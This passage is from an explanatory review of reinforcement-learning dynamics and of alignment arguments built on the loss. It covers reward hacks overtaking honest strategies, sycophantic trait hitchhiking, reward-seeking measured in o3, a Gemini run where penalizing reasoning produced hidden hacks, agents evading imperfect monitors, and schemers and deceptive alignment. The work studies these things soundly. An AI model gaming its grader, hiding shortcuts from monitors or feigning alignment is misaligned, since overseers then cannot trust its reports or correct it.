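where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A small constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero.

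| Passes among eight answers | Advantage of a pass, before and after dividing by σ | Advantage of a fail, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 → 2.65 | −0.125 → −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 → 0.38 | −0.875 → −2.65 |

Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. With eight samples per group, the sum of the absolute advantages in a group with one pass is 44% of the sum in a group with four passes before the division, and 66% after it. Groups whose samples all pass or all fail still contribute nothing.

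The original GRPO also gives every answer equal weight whatever its length, so each token of a long answer counts for less, as it does when documents have equal weight. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and encourages short correct answers more per token than long ones. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, removes the division by answer length and the division by $\sigma$. DAPO, another variant, gives tokens equal weight across answers and keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both correct and wrong answers. Discarding prompts whose answers all pass or all fail avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from a prompt it never solves.

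### Early strategies can lock in

The rule of probability times advantage gives a head start a lasting effect. "Answers" A and B can also stand for two strategies that work equally well. The gap between their scores grows at the rate $(\pi_A - \pi_B)(1 - J)$, which is positive as long as A is more likely than B and some attempts still fail. Each gain for A makes its next update larger relative to B's. Continuing the example above with very small steps gives:

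| Failed attempts (C) | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1% | 95% | 4% |

B ends up less common than it was at the start, although every use of it earned the full reward. A and B earn the same reward, so their starting probabilities determine which one becomes more common.

If two good strategies, A and B, start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but sampling usually makes their updates unequal. When A and B each have a probability of 20% and the rest have 60%, one of the two comes up more often than the other in about 78% of groups of eight. That strategy gets the larger update and is then more likely to come up in the next group. Repeated runs from the same starting model can therefore end with different strategies. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this variation because they bring the updates closer to the exact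 gradient.

A strategy that starts with a higher probability can, for a while, grow faster than one that earns more reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task succeeds 80% of the time, while a hack that exploits a flaw in the grader always earns the full reward of 1. The model starts with probabilities of 18% for the honest strategy, 2% for the hack and 80% for attempts that fail. The honest strategy's first update is about seven times as large as the hack's. Once the honest strategy has replaced nearly all the failures, the average reward is about 0.8. Only the hack then earns more than the average, so it begins to replace the honest strategy. With a step size of 1, a hack that still has a probability of 2% at that stage takes about 140 steps to reach 50%, and one with a probability of 0.2% takes about 1,280.

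In this model, the exact gradient always reaches the highest reward eventually, so the honest strategy remains only if training stops early enough. Sampling makes the outcome less certain. At a probability of 0.2%, the hack appears in only 1.6% of groups of eight samples, but a few early appearances can give it a much larger share than the exact gradient predicts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues on similar grounds that developers should influence what models try during RL, because the reward can evaluate only the behavior and motives that come up.

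### Runs that match in training and differ outside it

The same equations apply if A and B are motives rather than strategies. Suppose each of a model's attempts comes from one of three patterns of thought. An ineffective pattern always fails. An aligned pattern completes the task both in training and elsewhere. A misaligned pattern completes the task in training but does something else elsewhere. The reward depends only on whether the model completed the task in training, so the aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same reward. The table compares three runs when each reaches a 99% success rate in training.

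| Aligned / misaligned / ineffective at the start | Success in training | Success outside training |
|---|---|---|
| 15% / 5% / 80% | 99% | 96.5% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 99% | 49.5% |
| 5% / 15% / 80% | 99% | 2.5% |

The first and last runs have identical reward curves, and the middle run reaches the same level somewhat later. A developer who watched only the training reward could not tell which run had produced the misaligned model.

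All of this follows from the equations of a toy model in which each strategy or motive has its own parameter. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others with similar gradients. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test by first fine-tuning language models on a mixture of transcripts to give them competing patterns of behavior. RL then produced dynamics similar to those in the table. These models are still artificial, because the researchers trained the competing patterns into them.

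### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues measured how RL changes traits that the reward does not mention. A trait can be any property to which one can give a number $s$, such as whether an answer agrees with the user. Let $\omega$ be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait is then

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

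This is the Price equation from biology, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The first term, selection, is positive if answers with the trait gain probability. The second term accounts for changes in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because the same text has the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

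In the example with three answers, suppose that only A flatters the user. Its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38 in one step, so $\omega$ is 1.28 for A and the covariance is 0.08. Flattery becomes 8 percentage points more common, although B earned the same reward without it. Soubki and colleagues call this effect "trait hitchhiking".

The first test of the idea was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. During training, a trait spread if it was more common among good answers and became rarer if it was more common among bad ones. Even a useful trait could not spread if no answer showed it.

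They then trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of the four options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and they varied how often the suggestion was correct. After training, they tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. They measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when that option was suggested than when a different wrong option was suggested.

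| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| none given, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 each |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so the model could learn the arithmetic. In the 50% row, following every suggestion would earn only about half of the available reward, yet one of the three runs ended up doing almost exactly that. That run seems to have locked in copying early, since copying a letter is much easier to discover than multiplication. But the runs lasted only 100 updates, and longer training might have replaced copying with arithmetic, as the toy model predicts when a rarer strategy earns more.

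Estimates from the Price equation, averaged over the three runs in each condition, ended within 0.016 of the measured change. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activations. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which made the second term of the equation zero. Across steps, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, but accuracy kept rising afterwards.

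The close match is little evidence that the theory is right, because the Price equation is true by definition. Computing $\omega$ also requires the model from after the step, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. The experiments do provide evidence that the sampled estimates are accurate enough to use, and that rewarding only correct arithmetic can produce a model that copies wrong answers from its users.

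### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward and acting on it, could spread in the same way. People disagree about whether RL tends to produce it, partly because a model can learn which actions earn a high reward in each task without considering the grader. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to find conditions under which reward-seeking would become dominant.

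The theoretical model divides the AI's attempts at each task into those that use reasoning about reward and those that use a local skill, meaning a method specific to that task. Training changes how often the AI reasons about reward and how well each approach works. The more often the AI uses an approach, the faster that approach improves. On a single task, reasoning about reward can become the main approach if it starts out more successful and the local skill doesn't improve too quickly. It can also do so without a head start if it improves fast enough to catch up.

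When a model trains on many tasks, how fast a behavior grows depends on how much progress on one task carries over to the others. Suppose an update that strengthens reward-seeking on one task has a tenth of that effect on every other task. If the model trains on 100 tasks in parallel, reward-seeking on each task grows 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as it would if the model trained on that task alone. A more local skill, with only a hundredth of the effect on each other task, grows 1.99 times as fast.

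More varied training therefore favors reward-seeking in this model, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to become dominant, and this relationship roughly follows a power law. Simulations with tasks that varied in difficulty and in similarity to each other gave qualitatively the same result.

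*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the task without reasoning about reward does not help the model when it does reason about reward. One commenter objected that the paper's model leaves out how hard a strategy is to learn. If reward-seeking works only by using the local skill, it might be better to train that skill directly. The commenter added that arithmetic also carries over between tasks. The argument therefore favors any broadly useful way of thinking, and singling out reward-seeking requires a further assumption.

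Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework. Its Trait Selection Decomposition breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, and the researchers checked it on several models and RL pipelines. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking, because the model has less time to develop skills specific to each task.

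### Measuring reward-seeking in trained models

A model that follows its grader's preferences and one that follows its users' preferences behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users prefer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about those preferences, using thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's, the preferences were reversed. If both copies follow whatever they believe the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking on these tasks.

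The reversal was necessary because describing only one party's preferences had failed in earlier tests. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that EU law required a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership wanted that style too. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified, on short Python tasks, which party each of three models had been trained to please.

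Højmark and colleagues then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task completed.

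| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Results from coding tests count against one possible explanation, that later copies simply absorb the documents better and so respond more to any belief the documents instill. Averaged over 14 of these tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tried.

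They also found that training for one kind of misbehavior can increase reward-seeking more generally. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such increase. The two models' RL runs may differ in length, in task variety or in how easy the grader is to figure out, and the toy models suggest that any of these could matter. Both studies compared models at different stages of RL, so neither can isolate the effect of task variety. Isolating it would take runs from the same starting model with equal compute and different numbers of tasks.

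## Comparing models that reach the same loss

Two language models can finish training with the same loss even though they differ in size, random starting parameters, optimizer or training time. Equal loss often means roughly equal performance on common tasks, so users doing those tasks could swap one model for the other and notice little difference. It is a weaker guide to how the models handle unusual inputs or respond to further training.

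### Loss as a predictor of ability

The final loss itself is fairly easy to predict. As Biderman and colleagues note, laboratories use scaling laws to plan training runs and to notice early when a run is going wrong. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, it gives

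$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

This formula predicts a loss of 1.94 both for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and for a model with 30 billion parameters trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. It does not predict whether the two models can do the same things.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same text, using copies saved during training and twelve benchmarks. On each benchmark, scores plotted against loss followed roughly the same curve for all three sizes, so a small model did about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss with less training. On some benchmarks, including the exam questions of MMLU and the school mathematics of GSM8K, models of every size did no better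 than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2.

The researchers matched these models only on average loss. But the models shared their data, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and most of their design, and networks tend to learn the same examples in the same order, so the models' losses on most subsets of the text were probably close too. The experiment is good evidence that size and training time matter little once the loss is fixed, but it could show little about other differences.

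Predicting performance on individual tasks has been less successful. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published results and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases.

### Loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a predictor on a very large body of text produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mainly harness it. He proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the two rank models identically. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it still tracks perceived performance.

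OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the first rate, the correct token becomes about 2% more likely each year, and at the second, about 17%.

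If loss determined ability, ability should also have improved faster. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A one-point gain on the index may represent different amounts of improvement at different parts of the scale, so this is weaker evidence than directly comparing models with equal loss.

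Anthropic's chief science officer gave such comparisons in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The table gives the losses he discusses and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index, as 机器之心 reports them.

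| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company used its own data and units, so OpenAI's losses aren't comparable with Anthropic's. In OpenAI's list, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

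In these pairs, the loss is for the model before reinforcement learning and the score is for the model after it. Most of the gap in scores therefore probably comes from training that the loss does not cover, so the pairs do not show that pretraining led to different abilities at the same loss. The same applies to GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) singles out because their losses are similar although the models are almost three years apart.

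Loss predicts a model's score better when later training improves more steadily. 机器之心 gives the loss and score of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Ranking them by loss gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that one neighboring pair swaps places. An internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). However, newer models tend to have both lower losses and better later training, so the ranking can't separate their effects.

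Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open models improved at the same loss. He took 19 open reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of their training data, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the capability index from that loss and the release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The release date stands in for everything else that improved over the 18 months studied, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning.

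Some of the disagreement between loss and ability may come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% more tokens, a model that predicts the text as well as before has a loss per token about 9% lower. At a loss of 1, that is a drop of 0.09, equal to four years of progress at the pace before 2026. Ivanov's measure does not depend on the tokenizer. He also got similar results on web text and code, which counts against the suggestion that OpenAI's curve mainly reflects a growing share of code in the training data.

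A model with a higher loss can also be just as capable as one with a lower loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and adding other objectives to next-token prediction. Either change could raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

### Networks that random search finds

All the models discussed so far came from gradient-based training. Researchers can also study what a typical low-loss network does, regardless of how it was found. If nearly all low-loss parameter settings compute much the same function, almost any method will find that function, and the optimizer's path matters less.

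In the earlier linear model with the prediction $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, parameter settings with equally low loss can make very different predictions for a new input. Suppose we draw both parameters at random from a standard bell curve and keep only the pairs that fit the single training example, so that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. For the new input $(1, 0)$, these pairs predict 1 on average, the same as gradient descent from zero. But the standard deviation is 0.71, so about one pair in twenty predicts less than −0.4 or more than 2.4.

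Neural networks that classify images could be different, because many parameter settings produce the same labels. If one set of labels takes up a thousand times as much of the parameter space as another, randomly drawn parameters will produce it a thousand times as often.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained with SGD to networks found without computing gradients. The simplest gradient-free method drew random parameters repeatedly until a network classified every training image correctly. Another tried small changes and kept those that helped. Networks from both methods were about as accurate on new images as networks trained with SGD. All the networks gave the same label to each training image, which is a stricter match than having the same average loss.

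Drawing random networks until one classifies every training image correctly works only for tiny training sets. If a random network has an even chance on each of 32 images, independently, about one draw in 4 billion gets them all right. With 50,000 images, the search would take impossibly long.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by estimating probabilities instead of drawing networks. Mingard and colleagues treated each complete set of answers on a small test set as one function. They trained networks many times with SGD and counted how often each function appeared, then used a mathematical approximation for very wide networks to estimate how often random parameters that fit the training data would produce it. The two frequencies correlated strongly, and both were higher for simple functions with few errors. This is a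 more demanding test than Chiang and colleagues' comparison, since two equally accurate networks can be wrong about different images. The optimizer's settings also made a difference, but a smaller one.

How far the result extends depends on the network's shape. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) also compared random networks with SGD-trained ones on small training sets. Making networks wider improved accuracy on new data only with SGD, so that benefit came from the optimizer. Making them deeper lowered accuracy for both kinds.

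These experiments make it plausible that an image classifier generalizes mainly because of its architecture and data, and that gradient descent is a fast way to find what a random search would also find. They don't rule out that some optimizers strongly favor certain solutions. Dragutinović and colleagues' translation network reached zero training loss under both gradient descent and simplified Muon, but only gradient descent found the solution that worked on new combinations. Researchers also can't run a random search over the parameters of a large language model, so applying the volume argument to those models is an extrapolation.

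### Equal scores and different behavior

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared language models with exactly the same pretraining loss. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. Then they trained models that all reached it but differed in one respect. Some continued training after the loss had stopped falling, some were larger, and some used a different training algorithm. Despite their equal loss, the models differed in how well they later performed on other tasks.

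Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters move, predicted performance on those tasks. Suppose two models have the same loss, each with a single parameter at its best value, but the loss curves a hundred times as steeply for the second. If further training shifts the parameter by 0.1, the first model's loss might rise by 0.005 and the second's by 0.5. Liu and colleagues proved that the random noise in SGD favors flat solutions, so among models with the same loss, SGD tends to reach those that perform better on the tasks. But real language models never reach the lowest possible loss, so the result shows that differences between models with the same loss can matter, but not how much they matter in practice.

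*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a real model, though not at equal loss. It compares two saved copies of OLMo-1B, one after 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and one after 3 trillion. The copy with more pretraining had the lower pretraining loss, but after the same instruction tuning it did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Changes to its parameters, even random ones, did more damage to its performance.

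Image classifiers can be equally accurate on ordinary test data but differ in accuracy on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and more than 2 points on pixelated versions. They compared only average accuracy on the ordinary pictures, so some networks may already have differed on particular kinds of these pictures.

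Models with nearly the same average score can differ far more on particular kinds of examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, such as "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge". The worst copy got none of these right, and the best got 66%. Such pairs are rare in the training data, so answering "yes" whenever the words match barely raises a model's average loss.

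In both of these studies, the new inputs might just have been hard, and each network might have failed haphazardly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found systematic differences. They trained hundreds of small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One checks whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other also checks whether they nest properly. The string ")(" passes only the first check. On strings like this, some models followed the first rule and others followed the second. Matching the models on subsets of the training data would not have revealed this, because both rules give the right answer on every training example.

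Models whose attention followed the nesting of brackets on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, even when switching off the attention pattern showed that the model did not rely on it. Biderman and colleagues connect this result with other work in which copies of a model fall into clusters that generalize differently, each in its own low-loss region of parameter space. If training often ends in each of several such regions, then it is not true that nearly all low-loss parameters behave alike.

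### What a low average guarantees

Part of the link between loss and ability follows from the definition of cross-entropy. On new text from a fixed source, only a model that gives every token its true probability reaches the lowest possible loss. Any other model's excess loss equals the average, over contexts, of a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By a result called Pinsker's inequality,

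$$\text{average misplaced probability} \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{excess loss}}{2}},$$

where misplaced probability is the amount one would have to move between tokens to correct the prediction. With an excess loss of 0.01, it is at most 7% on average. Two such models must therefore make similar predictions in most contexts, whichever optimizer produced them. Liu and colleagues' models were close to this limit, so they differed mainly in their internal workings, which affected performance only once the models moved on to other tasks.

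For real language models the guarantee is looser. If 1.69 in the scaling law is the lowest possible loss, the model with 70 billion parameters has an excess of 0.25, and the bound is 35%. Two models with this loss could disagree widely and still satisfy the bound. They usually score alike on common benchmarks, but this is an empirical finding that probably depends on their similar data and architectures.

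The bound is also an average, and rare tokens can change an average a lot or hardly at all. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model instead gives each of these a probability of one in a billion, this adds 0.02 to the loss. That is about as much as OpenAI's models improved in a year before 2026, yet users might barely notice. If a model hasn't learned something it needs to predict one token in ten thousand, and gives the right token a probability of 1% instead of 90%, this adds only 0.00045 to the loss, less than a quarter of the difference between o1 and o3.

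Someone who suspected the second gap could measure the loss on those tokens alone, which would reveal a difference between two models with equal average loss. This works only for cases that the held-out text contains. Strings like ")(" never appeared in the bracket data, and some reinforcement learning runs also differ only on inputs outside training. Finding such differences requires testing the models on new inputs or examining their internals.

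## Alignment arguments that reason from the loss

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Many arguments in the field start from the fact that training lowers a loss or raises a reward. People use them to argue either that the trained system will be safe or that it will be dangerous. The four arguments below all depend on an assumption, usually unstated, about how evenly training works.

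### Bad behavior raises the loss, so training removes it

This argument assumes that bad behavior during training gets a high loss or a low reward, and that gradient descent changes whatever causes a high loss. A well-trained model should therefore behave well, at least in situations like those in its training data. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has defended a cautious version. He expects training to correct high-loss behavior given enough time, so his two remaining worries are failures that the optimizer has trouble fixing and failures that do catastrophic damage before training can correct them.

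The time needed to correct a failure depends partly on how common it is. Suppose a model fails on one example in 100,000, and each failure adds 5 units to the loss on that example. Correcting it lowers the average loss by 5/100,000, or 0.00005. Before 2026, OpenAI's models were improving on the company's own code fast enough to lower the loss by that much in less than a day. But in Kunstner and colleagues' simple model, where each class of examples has its own parameter, gradient descent with a step size of 1 would need about 69,000 steps to get halfway to correcting a class this rare.

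Real failures rarely depend on a parameter that affects nothing else. A model that insults users in a rare dialect probably does so for much the same reason it insults them in English, and training on English conversations would then correct both. Rare examples can also have a large effect if they all push the model toward the same change, as a few hundred planted documents do. Training should have the most trouble correcting failures that are rare and share little with the rest of the data.

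The first premise can also fail, because the loss or reward depends on what the grader detects. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for this small run, which was not part of any production model. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

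If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Discussing shortcuts raised the penalty, and training removed the discussion but not the shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

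*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentive in general terms, for an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. For example, suppose the agent completes 90% of its tasks if it ignores the rule and 50% if it follows the rule. Each completed task adds 1 to its reward, and each detected violation subtracts 2. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of violations, ignoring the rule earns $0.9 - 2d$ on average, which is more than the 0.5 earned by following it whenever $d$ is below 20%. Quadrupling the penalty lowers this threshold to 5%.

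The detection rate can also fall during training as the agent gets better at evading the monitor, so more training can make the system less safe. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not help enough, since an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

Developers can address each of these problems by sampling rare situations more often, using some monitors only for testing, and checking solutions as well as reasoning. The argument is therefore fairly strong for behavior that is common in training and easy to detect, but a low average loss gives little reason to extend it to rare or hidden behavior.

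### The best-scoring policy seeks reward, so training produces it

Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith have used a similar starting point to argue that ordinary training could produce dangerous models. Human graders make mistakes, so a model that works out what the grader will reward can get more reward than one that does what the developers want. Because training favors models that get more reward, it could produce one that seeks reward for its own sake, or a *schemer*, which seeks reward in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith also discusses a counting argument, which holds that there are far more ways to be a schemer than to have exactly the intended goal, because almost any long-term goal would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training.

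The argument needs the premise that training finds the best-scoring policy, or something close to it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects that reward is a signal that changes the model, and that the model need not want it. He distinguishes four things that people mean by "loss":

- the numbers that a program computes during training
- the mathematical function behind those numbers
- a goal that the developers hope the function represents
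- something that the model itself tries to minimize

If a model does its task well, training reinforces whatever thinking led to that, whether the model was aiming at the task or at the reward. So something other than the reward has to explain why a model would end up aiming at the reward.

Turner also stresses that a model learns only from what it does. Suppose past rewards have taught an agent to look for raspberries, which each give a reward of 1, and a blueberry that gives 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the agent never enters the maze, no update makes it want blueberries. An agent that understood its own training might stay out to keep its current goals. One objection is that an agent with that much foresight would also predict the reward of 100, and would go and get it if it planned by predicting reward.

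Christiano replies more generally that if model A has a lower loss than model B, that is a strong initial reason to expect training to produce A, even though gradient descent does not always find the optimum. He doubts that exploration is much of an obstacle, because unless developers work hard to make the reward perfect, ordinary training will include cases where doing the task and earning the reward require different behavior. The model doesn't need an unusual experience to encounter them. Turner answers that this argument gives a reason why an outcome should happen but does not explain how training would produce it. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

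Results on unequal learning support part of each position. Earning more reward does give a policy an advantage, but a real training run can end before that advantage matters. In the toy model of a coding agent, a hack that earned more reward always became dominant eventually, but only slowly if it started out rare. Measured reward-seeking grew during training in OpenAI's o3 but not in Olmo 3.

The counting argument is also weak because different goals need not be equally likely. In the random-search experiments, simple functions took up far more of the parameter space than complex ones. Nobody has measured how much of a large language model's parameter space leads to scheming.

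### Selection and starting tendencies

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, proposed in December 2025, combines the two sides. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will drive the AI's behavior once it is in use, one draws a causal diagram from the AI's actions, through test results and reward, to the pattern's later influence, and then looks for the patterns that would do most to bring about their own influence.

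Three kinds of pattern do equally well in the basic version:

| Kind of pattern | What it aims at | Likely behavior in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or its own continued influence | Keeps doing whatever gets reinforced |
| Schemer | Something that influence would help it get later | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Kludge | A mix of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the user | Depends on the mix |

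All three motivations can produce the same behavior in training, so the reward can't determine which one the AI ends up with. If the reward has flaws, the intended motivation may earn less reward than any of them, because ignoring instructions then sometimes earns more than following them.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian updating, in which the result depends on both the starting probabilities and the evidence. They do not conclude that the AI will have one of the best-scoring patterns. Suppose reward-seeking starts with a hundredth of the influence of an ordinary kludge, and each round of training raises this ratio by 1%. The two then have equal influence after about 460 rounds. If training stops after 200 rounds, reward-seeking has only about 7% of the kludge's influence, even though it scored better throughout.

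Selection also continues outside the training run, because developers test their models and change the training when they don't like the results. For example, they could offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful and see whether it accepts. This would expose a pure reward-seeker, but a schemer that wanted to be deployed might refuse.

The model works less well if each update depends heavily on what the AI has already learned. For example, if graders catch an AI using a crude hack early in training and penalize it a few times, the AI might never try a subtler version that would have escaped detection and earned more. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model would not predict motivations well if such effects dominate. Mallen has since emphasized that the model also leaves out the possibility that AIs change their own motivations by reflecting on them, or that groups of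 AIs pass ideas to one another, much as culture shapes human motives.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about learning speeds and starting points. Apollo Research offers its decomposition of training pressures partly to test such arguments with measurements, because the debate still relies mostly on qualitative reasoning.

### Whether the order of learning matters for deceptive alignment

A model is *deceptively aligned* if it has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training to protect that goal. In the usual account, the model first acquires a goal that roughly matches the reward. Later it learns that it is being trained and would be changed if it behaved badly, so it behaves as the developers want. This behavior produces little loss, so the gradient does little to change the goal.

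The same reasoning favors safety if the model acquires the intended goal before it understands its situation. The model will then also behave well, so training will leave that goal in place. In both cases, as in gradient starvation, whatever earns a low loss first removes the signal that could have taught the model something else.

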